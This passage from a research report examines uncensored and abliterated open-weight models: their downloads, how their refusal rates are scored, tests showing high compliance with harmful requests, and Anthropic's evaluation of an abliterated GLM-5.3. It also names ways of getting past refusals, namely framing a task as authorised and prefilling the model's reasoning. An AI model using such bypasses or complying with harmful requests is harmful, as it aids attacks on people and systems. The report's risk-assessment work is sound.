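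The repositories in that study had 43.1 million downloads in total by September 2025, excluding 837 repositories with no download figure. By comparison, a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million. Lambert and Brand report that Alibaba's Qwen models had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026.

Lin and colleagues use a broader definition that includes some unaltered models. Three unaltered Mistral releases alone had 42.5 million downloads, nearly as many as all the models in Sokhansanj's collection combined.

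All these totals include repeat downloads by the same person. According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, the company offers the more detailed logs needed for unique counts only as an add-on to a business plan, so outside researchers have to work with the raw figures. Hugging Face avoids counting a single download of a multi-file model more than once by counting only requests for certain files in each repository, according to *Models Download Stats*.

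Lambert and Brand point out that bots and automated software tests also inflate the totals, particularly for small models. This probably affects uncensored models more than most, because so many of them are small.

The totals leave out other kinds of use. Many people get their models from Ollama. According to 10a Labs, applications built on uncensored models mention Ollama about three times as often as direct downloads from Hugging Face. The totals also leave out use through commercial hosting, though this was probably rare for uncensored models in October 2025. Sokhansanj found only one that month among the 529 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models running on other companies' servers.

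Lambert and Brand still consider downloads a fair guide to relative popularity, because download counts correlate strongly with the other usage data available. But their evidence comes from mainstream models, and nobody has comparable data for uncensored models that people run on their own computers.

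## What do tests of the modified models show?

In independent tests, modified models answered most harmful requests. These tests cover only a small share of the modified models online, and they mostly measure whether a model answers rather than how good the answer is. Some uploaders publish their own results, usually refusal counts or scores on general exams.

### What uploaders publish

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, claims that no mechanism exists for evaluating derivatives before people use them. This is easier to defend than the common, broader claim that derivatives go online with no evaluation at all. Hugging Face's standard model card has sections on risks and limitations, but uploaders can leave them empty.

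Some uploaders report tests voluntarily. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) takes the closest look at derivatives. It gathered 1,253 retrained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, including small add-on files that modify it. A keyword filter kept 521 of their model cards, which a language model then read. It found that 436 described how the uploader had trained the model and 148 named the training data, but only 60 mentioned any safety aim or safety measure, which is 12% of the cards that passed the filter and under 5% of the whole collection. The number that reported a safety test must be lower, because cards that only stated an aim were also counted.

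Studies of Hugging Face as a whole disagree about how often models come with evaluation information. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) checked 500 models by hand and found that about 74% gave none. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation results on more than 90% of 100 model cards. The samples or the criteria must have differed greatly, so neither figure is a safe average for the hub. Studies of cards also miss the worst cases, which are models with no card. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that 60% of 55,280 models had none.

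Evidence on safety tests is more consistent. The cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) checked about 98,000 models for standard documentation items and found a safety risk assessment for 9.8% of them. That figure may be too low, because the study's method evidently misses some of what uploaders write. It found the performance metrics field empty for every model, although many cards contain benchmark scores.

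Even popular models seldom come with a usable account of safety testing. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models in January 2026. About three quarters of the model cards had some safety-specific content, and 256 contained words related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. But the safety sections often consisted of general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, with no details of how anyone had tested it, what had gone wrong or under what conditions its safeguards failed. More popular models were no better documented than less popular ones.

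None of these studies counts uncensored models separately. Makers of these models have a particular reason to measure refusals, because a low refusal rate attracts users. Venice.ai's own figure for the modified Mistral model it commissioned is a refusal rate of 2.2%, according to 10a Labs.

The automated tool used to make more than half of the new uncensored models in early 2026 also runs tests. It tries many versions of an edit and counts how many of 100 harmful prompts each version refuses. It also measures how much the start of each version's answers to harmless prompts differs from the original model's. Anyone who uses the tool therefore has two test results, whether or not they put them on the model card. Neither test measures whether a model can help someone do serious harm.

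Researchers sometimes publish much fuller results. Young posted 41 of the modified models from his comparison of old and new releases, after testing them on refusals, mathematics, coding and general knowledge.

Perplexity, an AI search company, also published tests of R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it released in February 2025. It had retrained the model to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. Perplexity asked the model more than 1,000 questions about sensitive subjects, in several languages, and had people and language models judge whether the answers were evasive. It reported that the new model matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

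Those tests suited the purpose of R1 1776, which was to answer political questions without becoming less capable. They don't address the main safety question, which is whether the retraining also made the model less likely to refuse requests about weapons or malware.

### How testers score a refusal

A model's refusal count depends heavily on who or what does the counting. The method that takes the least effort is keyword matching, in which a program searches each answer for phrases typical of a refusal, such as "I cannot". The automated tool searches the first 100 tokens of each answer for 33 such markers.

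Keyword matching may count a response as a refusal when the model gives full instructions but adds a disclaimer. It also counts a response as compliance when the model changes the subject or produces vague filler without any of the usual refusal phrases.

Many researchers instead use a language model as an automatic judge to classify, from the request and the answer, whether the model refused. This catches more of the meaning, but judges also make mistakes, so researchers usually check them against human labels. Young cites a study that did this using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword matching scored 0.37, the judge WildGuard 0.61, and language models trained specifically to detect refusals about 0.81.

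In Young's tests, keyword matching and WildGuard agreed fairly well on the original models (kappa 0.73) but much less on the 42 models he had modified for his main comparison (kappa 0.39). When the keyword program read only the first 100 tokens, the two methods gave almost identical average refusal rates, but only because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. For a typical modified model, their refusal rates differed by 7 percentage points.

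The gap was much larger for eight modified models that other people had posted. Keyword matching on the full answers gave a refusal rate of 22.9%, while WildGuard gave 6.4%. Young's explanation is that modified models often still add warnings late in long answers that otherwise comply. But he also cites an informal, unreviewed comparison with the opposite result, in which keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals in 100 answers and a language model found more than 33. He had no human labels, so he couldn't tell which method was right.

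This makes it hard to compare the refusal rates that uploaders advertise, because the same model could have a rate of 2% by one method and 20% by another.

The choice of judge matters too. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj labelled 300 answers himself, using six categories that included full compliance, partial compliance and refusal. He then compared five language models' labels with his own.

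| Judge | Chose the same category | Agreed on whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to grade the answers for his published results. Llama 3.3 would have mistaken compliance for non-compliance, or the reverse, in nearly a third of them. GPT-5's agreement with him is remarkably high for a choice among six categories, and two people would probably disagree more often. Because he was the only person labelling, the agreement shows that GPT-5 applied his standard, but not whether others would share it.

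### Answers that comply but don't help

Young used a classifier to detect harmful content, and it found some in 75% of the answers that WildGuard had not counted as refusals. The other 25% were classified as neither refusals nor harmful.

Many answers were also incomplete, because Young limited each one to 512 tokens, roughly 400 words. About two thirds of the answers that weren't refusals reached that limit, so the judges could tell that the model had started to comply, but not whether it would have finished the task.

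It is hard to test whether a dangerous answer is correct, because someone has to know the right answer and be willing to check it. Researchers in one study that Young cites avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless subjects. They then used jailbreaks to get past the refusals and marked the answers like an ordinary exam. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. This shows that getting past a refusal can remove most of a model's usefulness, but the experiment used prompts and left the weights alone, so its result may not apply to abliteration.

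Another study he cites tested abliterated coding models. The models agreed to insert security flaws into programs, but their size limited how often they succeeded, which a compliance rate does not measure.

### The Drexel test

Sokhansanj at Drexel University ran the largest test that was devoted to publicly posted uncensored models and measured each one's compliance in detail. He gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%.

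Sokhansanj drafted the prompts with DeepSeek R1 and revised them by hand. He avoided well-known prompt collections because the makers of uncensored models may have trained on them. Apart from three simple jailbreaks, the prompts were direct requests. They covered subjects such as drug production, fraud, discrimination and disinformation, and some came from European or Chinese regulations.

The Chinese category makes the average compliance rate harder to interpret because it combines requests to hack a government database with a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Most readers outside China would not call such a poem unsafe.

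Compliance rose from practically zero to more than 75% for directly harmful instructions, including phishing scripts, and rose least for prompts that asked for biased or discriminatory content. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals care less about this kind of request and so include fewer examples of it in their training data.

Larger models were not consistently more compliant. A model with about 14 billion parameters came sixth, ahead of several much larger ones, and a compressed copy came second. The most compliant model was a merge that answered almost every prompt. Models that combined abliteration with further training were also among the more compliant. Since the makers used different methods on different original models, the test can't show which method is best at removing refusals.

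The 80% average may also not apply to uncensored models in general. Sokhansanj chose candidates by size and recency within each family, so the test favoured large, recent models. The smallest model tested had about 14 billion parameters, while the most common size in his collection was about 8 billion. Ten of the 20 tested models had "Qwen" in their names and only three had "Llama", although Llama models made up about half of the collection. The Llama derivatives were among the least compliant, so a sample that matched the collection might have had a lower average.

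The five unmodified models were the originals of only some of the 20 modified models, so comparing the two groups isn't a before-and-after test either. One of the five, a small model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1, complied with 39% of the prompts, while the other four averaged about 14%. These details affect the size of the gap between modified and unmodified models, but the gap is too wide for them to explain fully.

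The test counted partial compliance as compliance and nonsense as non-compliance. Only 0.6% of the modified models' answers were errors and 2.6% were nonsense, so the models still functioned. But the test can't establish Sokhansanj's conclusion that refusals can be removed without making a model less capable, because he did not check the answers for accuracy, and a fluent answer may be wrong.

Lin and colleagues tested 84 models to check their program. The model they had suspected because of its training data answered 51 of 55 harmful requests.

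### The terrorism pilot

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, included two modified models in a pilot test of 27 models. Third parties had made both from open-weight models and posted them on mainstream hubs. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with 100%. The organisation's director, Hadley, published the results in CTC Sentinel.

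The pilot tested 26 ways terrorists could misuse AI, drawn from a list of 152. It collected nearly 2,500 answers, or about 90 per model. In each request, the user said they wanted to cause harm, gave no harmful purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. The testers asked each question once and did not follow up after a refusal.

Across the pilot, 57% of answers were full refusals. Changing the stated purpose from harm to research, without changing the technical content, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. A model that complies with everything doesn't vary in this way, so its user doesn't have to invent an acceptable purpose.

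Hadley calls all his figures lower bounds, because a real user could rephrase a request or keep trying. This is a good argument about the ordinary models, but it matters little for the modified ones, whose figures were already at or near the maximum.

The pilot also measured whether the answers were useful, which most compliance tests do not. For each prompt, the testers ran equivalent web searches, collected what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much the model added. About a third of answers gave real help beyond the search results. Of the 27 models, 15 produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Nine produced technically accurate instructions that someone could act on.

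Those totals combine modified and unmodified models, so they don't show how much removing refusals contributed, though they do show that many models with their safeguards in place already gave such answers. The pilot tested only two modified models and collected one answer to each prompt, so it is better evidence that nearly complete compliance is possible than of how common it is.

### Lost accuracy

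Most modified models that researchers have tested lose little general ability, but some lose a lot. Young gave his 42 main models five tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and two kinds of programming. Their average scores ranged from 4.2 points below the originals' to 0.9 points above. He considers a difference of one or two points on a single test too small to distinguish from noise.

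Losses on some exams were larger than these averages. One modified OLMo model lost 13 points on a programming exam while its average stayed within the range above. In an extra experiment outside the main group, Young adjusted one removal method to work better on models with a certain internal design. On the newer Gemma model, this lowered the refusal rate by a further 20 points, but it also lowered the average exam score by 21 points and the score on one of the programming exams by 53.

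Removing refusals more completely doesn't always do such damage. The four publicly posted models that refused less than Young's best versions had average exam scores within one point of the original models' scores.

The automated tool measures how much a model has changed by comparing only the first token of each answer with the original model's. Across 56 modified models, this measure had practically no correlation with the loss of ability. Comparing whole answers worked better. A model card may therefore report little change even though the model has become noticeably worse at programming.

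Young ran all his models at full precision, so his exams don't show the combined loss in the quantised copies that many people use.

Removing refusals also benefited ordinary users. Young gave the models 350 harmless prompts, many of which resembled harmful ones, and 41 of his 42 main models refused significantly fewer of them than before.

### Changes unrelated to refusals

Abliteration can also change a model's decisions on tasks it would not have refused. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had models predict whether share prices would rise or fall. Given the same information, abliterated versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model predicted a rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen.

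Each model played the research director of an investment fund. All the models received the same analysts' reports and debate transcript. Every week for 18 weeks, they made a prediction about each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange. Fafuła had them make each prediction five times, for 5,400 predictions per model and 21,600 in total. The two original models never refused, so any change in the abliterated versions had to be a side effect of abliteration.

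The models also had to state their confidence and write one sentence criticising their own decision. The table shows how the abliterated versions differed from the originals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that the price would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | −0.95 | −2.17 |
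| Predictions that covered only one week | −0.2 points | −42.0 points |

The increase in optimism is the best-supported result. Fafuła wrote down this hypothesis before collecting the data, and the 95% confidence intervals were well above zero, at 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. The increase appeared among both large and medium-sized companies.

The other results are less reliable. Fafuła had predicted that abliteration would reduce the number of decisions made with very low confidence, but hardly any model made such decisions in the first place. He had also promised to finalize his list of uncertainty words before the run but did so only afterward. He reports both problems and treats the language results as exploratory.

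Confidence fell very slightly for Gemma and rose by a larger amount for Qwen, which counts against the intuitive idea that removing refusals simply makes a model less inhibited. A general loss of ability doesn't explain the results well either, because both Qwen models followed the required format equally well but made considerably different decisions. However, the abliterated Gemma model did become somewhat less specific about what would change its decision.

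More optimism didn't improve the models' investment results. The main Polish share index rose by 15.4% during the period, which favoured predictions of a rise. The abliterated Gemma model did better than the original when the large-company index rose and worse when it fell, and none of the four models beat buying shares and holding them.

Fafuła's work also shows that such tests can easily go wrong. The abliterated Gemma repository contained an outdated template, the file that arranges instructions and messages before the model reads them. The template garbled the instructions, so Fafuła discarded the first run and repeated it with the original template. In an earlier pilot, he had compared models compressed with different tools, and the main finding disappeared when he used uncompressed versions. A downloaded derivative can therefore behave differently because of its template or compression,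 as well as the deliberate changes to its weights.

The study is a draft by an independent researcher and covers one task and two pairs of models. One person made both abliterated models, so the optimism may come from that person's editing method rather than from abliteration in general. Even so, an exam score would not have revealed the optimism. It matters most to people who use an abliterated model as an agent that makes decisions for them, since they may assume that the model differs from the original only in what it refuses.

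### How few models researchers have tested

Sokhansanj, Young, Hadley and Fafuła tested a total of at most 32 modified models that other people had posted. That is less than 1% of the 3,471 original uncensored models that 10a Labs found. Adding the 84 from Lin and colleagues brings the total to at most 116, or about 3%. Both percentages are rough, because some of the tested models were copies and Lin and colleagues use a broader definition. Researchers have also tested models that they modified themselves. Those tests help explain the methods but don't show how a particular downloaded model will behave.

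Most of these tests measured compliance. Young's exams tested ordinary knowledge and skills, and Fafuła studied decisions about shares. Only the terrorism pilot, which included two modified models, compared dangerous answers with what a person could find elsewhere.

Testing every model may not be necessary. A few accounts receive most of the downloads, so tests of their most popular models would cover a large part of actual use, but Sokhansanj didn't consider downloads when he chose his 20 models.

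## What does an evaluation of the original release say about its derivatives?

Developers and government institutes usually test a model as released. Their results on refusals and on a provider's filters are almost no use for judging a derivative. Capability results mostly apply to a derivative too, but only if the original model attempted the tasks. If it refused many of them, its score understates what a derivative that attempts them all can do.

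### Refusal rates and filters

Z.ai released GLM-5.3, one of the most capable open-weight models, in August 2026. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the model and removes its refusals runs it without any of these protections, so a test of all three together applies only to Z.ai's own service.

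CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers the previous version, reports capabilities and safeguards separately. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, adds that the safeguard tests measured only resistance to prompt-based jailbreaks, and that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

The original model's refusal rate doesn't predict how many of its refusals will remain after modification either. Young compared two original OLMo models that refused about equally often, but after the same treatment, one kept a much larger share of its refusals than the other. Even the same method applied to the same model can give very different results, so each derivative has to be tested separately. A model card for a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B reports no refusals on 100 test prompts. Young applied that method to the same model twice, using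 the default settings both times, and the resulting models refused 59 and 63 out of 100.

A derivative will usually still answer whatever the original answered, so the original's compliance rate is a rough lower limit on the derivative's. But this holds only for the kind of use the evaluators tested. In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024), the unmodified Llama model refused all 28 harmful requests in an ordinary chat. When the researchers gave it tools and let it act on the requests, it refused only 7 and completed 18.

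### Trying and succeeding

A simple formula separates a model's willingness from its ability:

observed success = chance that the model tries × chance that it succeeds when it tries

In a hypothetical example, a model tries 20% of the tasks in a test and refuses the rest. It succeeds at half of the tasks it tries, so its score is 0.20 × 0.50, or 10%. Somebody then removes its refusals. The derivative tries 95% of the tasks and succeeds at 47% of those, because the edit did some damage, so its score is 0.95 × 0.47, or about 45%. The derivative scores more than four times as high as the original despite being a little less able, so a reader who saw only the original's score would badly underestimate the derivative.

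If the evaluators also publish how many of the same tasks the model refused, readers can correct the score for refusals by dividing it by the share of tasks the model tried. The result is the model's chance of success when it tries a task. Here the model scored 10% and tried 20% of the tasks, so that chance is 50%. The correction assumes that the refused tasks were about as hard as the others.

Without that assumption, the original's results still give a range for the derivative's score, provided that removing refusals makes the model try every task and doesn't affect its ability. The score stays the same if the derivative fails every task the original refused, and rises by the original's refusal rate if it succeeds at all of them. In the example, the derivative could score anything from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to be useful. If the original had refused only 2% of the tasks, the range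 would be 10% to 12%, and the original's score would be a good estimate of the derivative's.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, tested the official GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated cyberattacks, each with several dependent stages. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three of the attacks at least once. Because refusals didn't lower this result, removing them can't raise it. An abliterated version with no other changes would probably do about as well or slightly worse.

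### How well the formula works

*Willing but Unable*, by Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026), provides the data to check this formula. The researchers wanted insecure programs for training software that detects security flaws, so they asked three Qwen coding models, with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, to add an SQL injection flaw to safe Python programs. This kind of flaw lets an attacker send commands to a program's database.

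The researchers used 20 longer web applications and 50 short programs, and ran the test three times on each original model and its abliterated version. Three automatic detectors checked the results, and two of the researchers examined every program that a detector flagged.

In the table, the prediction is the original's success rate divided by the share of requests that it didn't refuse.

| Model and programs | Original refused | Original succeeded | Predicted success without refusals | Abliterated version succeeded |
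|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, longer | 0% | 32% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 billion, short | 7% | 50% | 54% | 48% |
| 7 billion, longer | 73% | 22% | 81% | 90% |
| 7 billion, short | 5% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 14 billion, longer | 100% | 0% | no prediction possible | 88% |
| 14 billion, short | 100% | 0% | no prediction possible | 97% |

All four predictions are within 10 points of the actual result. The correction mattered most for the 7-billion-parameter model on longer programs, where the original's raw score of 22% was 68 points too low. But this prediction is based on only 16 answers, because the original refused the other 44 requests. The other three predictions were slightly too high. Minor damage from the edit would explain this, but so might variation between runs.

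The formula can't predict anything for the 14-billion-parameter model, because the original refused every task. It scored zero, as a model unable to do any of the tasks would, yet it could do nearly all of them. On the longer programs, the original scores ranked the three models in the wrong order of ability, with the smallest first and the largest last.

Removing refusals didn't help the smallest model because it had hardly refused anything. It sometimes copied the safe program and added only a comment, or changed an unrelated part and left the database query safe. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals lets a model use ability it already has but doesn't add any.

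Given the same instruction, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 73% of the requests about longer programs but only 5% of those about short ones. Evaluators therefore can't use the refusal rate from one test to correct the score from another. They need to record refusals on the same tasks they use to measure ability.

The formula also works reasonably well for the Llama model with tools. The original model tried 21 of the 28 tasks and completed 18, so the formula predicts that it would complete 24 if it tried all 28. After the researchers suppressed its refusals, it completed 26 and refused or otherwise failed the other 2.

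These tasks are easy compared with a real attack, and the coding study covers one family of models, one programming language and one kind of flaw. Carleo and colleagues also kept only abliterated models that passed checks for refusals and coherent output. People who post derivatives don't have to check anything, so their models may be worse.

### Where the formula fails

The tasks that a model refuses may be harder than the ones it tries. In the invented example, if the derivative succeeds at half of the tasks that the original tried (20% of the total) but only a fifth of those it newly attempts (75% of the total), it would score 25% instead of 45%. The refused tasks may also be no harder, because a model may refuse a request for its wording rather than its difficulty. In the coding study, the longer programs that the 7-billion-parameter model had refused were no harder for it than the ones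 it had rewritten.

A model can also hold back without openly refusing, by giving a vague or incomplete answer. If graders count that answer as a failed attempt, they underestimate what the model could do with the same request once its refusals are removed.

Even rare refusals matter in long tasks. If a model has a 95% chance of continuing at each step of a 32-step attack, and the steps are independent, it has only a 19% chance of getting through all 32 without refusing. Evaluators who measured a 5% refusal rate on single requests might wrongly conclude that refusals had little effect on the longer test.

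A model's chance of attempting a task and its chance of succeeding can also depend on each other. Abliteration may damage the knowledge a model needs for the tasks it no longer refuses. Some developers may cause such failures deliberately. Young cites a defence that makes a model give false answers to most dangerous requests once its refusals have been removed. Such a derivative would have a high compliance rate and a low success rate, so the original's capability result would greatly overstate the derivative's usefulness to an attacker.

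A capability score can also be misleading for both the original and the derivative. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs the memorized code gave the model an early clue, and in others it only supported what the model had already found. An abliterated version would presumably have memorized the same code and get a similar score, but neither score would reliably predict how the model performs on software outside its training data.

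### More compliance without more competence

The experiment that Young cites is from *Ablating Safety*, by Isaac David and Arthur Gervais (2026), who suppressed a refusal feature in three small Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, but the security score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

The result is weaker evidence than it seems that refusal removal makes a model much more willing to help with harmful requests but hardly any better at them, because the two measures came from different prompts. The security score came from 30 legitimate defensive tasks, such as repairing insecure code, and the compliance rate from 10 harmful requests. The models refused only 17% of the security tasks before the edit and still refused 11% after it, so there was little room for the score to improve.

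The formula predicts this result almost exactly. A score of 0.46 with 17% refusals implies a score of about 0.55 on the tasks that the models tried. With 11% refusals, the overall score should be about 0.49, and it was 0.50. The experiment therefore doesn't show that removing refusals adds little to the score of a model that refuses most of a test's tasks. The 14-billion-parameter coding model went from zero to about 90%.

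Even the small gain in the security score may be due to chance. When David and Gervais suppressed a random pattern instead of the refusal feature, the models also refused 11% of the security tasks and scored 0.47. In a smaller pilot test, suppressing the refusal feature lowered the security scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12.

The rise in unsafe compliance is much larger, but it is based on 30 answers before the edit and 30 after. David and Gervais also counted any answer that didn't refuse and contained step-by-step language as unsafe compliance, whether or not the steps would work. They suppressed the feature only while the models were running, so the result may differ for abliterated models, whose weights have been permanently changed.

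Evaluators can sometimes reduce refusals without changing the model. When David and Gervais told the models that the security tasks were authorised, refusals fell from 17% to 11%, and unsafe compliance didn't rise. Fewer refusals make a capability result somewhat more relevant to derivatives, although telling the model that a task is authorised wouldn't be enough if it refused nearly everything.

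### When a derivative is more capable

With further training, a derivative can gain abilities that its original didn't have. David and Gervais trained the same small Qwen models on 240 examples of authorised security work, and their average security score rose from 0.46 to 0.87. Fewer refusals can account for only a small part of this increase, because the models would have scored about 0.55 if they had tried every task at their original level of ability.

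Some of the increase may reflect the trained models' familiarity with the expected answer format, since the answers were scored with simple rules. The researchers checked four repair tasks by running the code, and the trained models passed two while the original models passed one.

Z.ai did something similar on a much larger scale before it released GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Anyone with suitable tasks and enough computing power can train an open-weight model further in the same way, and an evaluation of the original can't predict how much the model will improve.

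The original's safety training may also have lowered its scores slightly. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), an earlier study by Young, cites the makers of Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model based on Mistral 7B. They reported that removing the built-in alignment from their training data improved the model's performance, but warned that the model would probably produce problematic text when asked.

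Merging can also add abilities. Evaluating only one parent model would miss any that come from the other, so evaluators would have to test the merged model itself.

A derivative can also do more than the original did in its evaluation because people have built better tools around it. In June 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a toolkit that let language models with no special training in cybersecurity succeed in multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers. A better toolkit would help the original model just as much, so the improvement doesn't really come from the modification. But it means that a capability result can become outdated even if the weights stay the same.

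Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. A model that succeeds at a task 12% of the time would succeed at least once in ten attempts 72% of the time, if the attempts were independent. A company that runs a model can notice repeated attempts at an attack and block the account, but nobody does this when a person runs a derivative at home.

### When a derivative is less capable

The original's capability score is usually a reasonable estimate of a derivative's, though often slightly too high. Most of the modified models that Young tested lost little ability, but careless editing can make a derivative less capable than its original.

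Quantisation can reduce ability too, but a quantised model can still be useful for harmful tasks. Carleo and colleagues ran all their models as 4-bit copies on a laptop without a separate graphics card, and the two larger abliterated models still succeeded at about 90% or more of the tasks. The researchers didn't run the same test at full precision, so the study doesn't show how much quantisation reduced the models' performance. The reduction may also be greater on harder tasks, because one mistake can ruin a long sequence of steps.

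Evaluators may also give a model far more time and computing power than most users can. A person who runs a heavily compressed copy with a short time limit may get worse results than the evaluation reported, even if the uncensoring itself did no damage.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic published an evaluation of both GLM-5.3 and an abliterated version of it, which lets readers compare the same large model before and after refusal removal. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open-weight ones, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that open-weight models are dangerous.

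GLM-5.3's capability results are high for an open-weight model. On ExploitBench, a test in which models try to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that only vetted users can access, did so in 56 of 410 (13.7%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

On an internal Anthropic test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of them and Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 didn't succeed at any, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* adds that two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored zero.

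Z.ai's own ExploitBench score is 54.4%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, far above Anthropic's figure of 12.2%. The two figures probably measure different things, since Anthropic's includes only complete exploits. Applying an original model's score to a derivative therefore requires knowing what counts as success and how often the original refused.

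Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU hours, costing about $4,400, to make the abliterated version. The Italian article *Anthropic avverte sulle capacità di hacking di GLM-5.3* (2026) says that this included testing, and that Anthropic thought an expert team might do it for $1,200. Anthropic's researchers had no previous experience with abliteration, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı*. Tom's Hardware attributes the 2,200 hours to GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, while the other accounts attribute them to GLM-5.3 itself.

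Most users wouldn't have to modify the model themselves. Kumari reports that several developers released modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch.

The official GLM-5.3 model refused more than 90% of the harmful requests in three public test sets. After abliteration, it refused about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Other press accounts give different figures for what seems to be the same result. Tom's Hardware reports 6% for GLM-5.3, which is about the average of those three figures, and 14% for the Flash version. DonanımHaber mentions only the 3%.

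The abliterated version did about as well as the original on tests of scientific ability. ITmedia reports that its results on some of the cyber tests were only a few per cent lower. The original's capability results were therefore a good guide to the derivative's, at least on these tests, but its refusal rate was no guide to how the derivative would behave.

The formula predicts this for a model that tries the tasks in a capability test. The official GLM-5.3 refuses most openly harmful requests, but it refused none of the simulated attacks in Irregular's tests, which suggests that refusals don't greatly lower its scores on technical tasks. If the official model also tried nearly every task on ExploitBench, an abliterated version should produce about 50 exploits in 410 attempts, or slightly fewer.

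The official model's refusals were also fairly easy to bypass without changing the weights. It refused when Anthropic's researchers asked directly for help with a malicious cyber task, but complied 64% of the time when they presented the task as an authorised security exercise, and 92% of the time when they wrote the beginning of its reasoning. The abliterated version complied every time. Abliteration therefore improves reliability more than access for an attacker who already knows such tricks.

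Anthropic says these methods didn't work on its own Claude models with their safeguards in place. This is a fair comparison of what an outsider can do with each product, but it doesn't show that Claude's trained refusals are harder to remove. Nobody outside Anthropic can try to abliterate Claude, because the company doesn't publish the weights.

Outside assessments support the capability findings. CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released by mid-September, and Irregular called its result the strongest it had recorded for such a model. Z.ai emphasised defence in its public reply. Li Zixuan, who runs its global operations, said GLM-5.3 had helped protect 389 open-source projects and found 4,249 vulnerabilities in them.

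The cost of running the model limits who can use these abilities. Tom's Hardware estimates that the full GLM-5.3 needs a server with eight high-end Nvidia processors, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens per second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. Both figures are probably too high for anyone who runs several attempts at once, since the server can process many requests in parallel.

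The smaller Flash version is much cheaper to use. In one of Anthropic's experiments, it combined two publicly known flaws into a working exploit with 20 minutes of human work and eight hours of processing. The processing would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, but those are for the official model on Z.ai's own service, where the company can still screen requests.

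## Which release evaluations have tested a modified version?

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI made a version with the refusals removed, and it published tests of that version. No comparable test is known for the other releases discussed here. British and American government institutes have evaluated several Chinese open-weight models, but they left the trained refusals in place in their published tests. Anthropic published tests of an abliterated GLM-5.3 about a month after Z.ai released the weights.

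A capability score from such a test still applies to an uncensored version if the model attempted nearly all the tasks, so the refusal rate the evaluators observed matters.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

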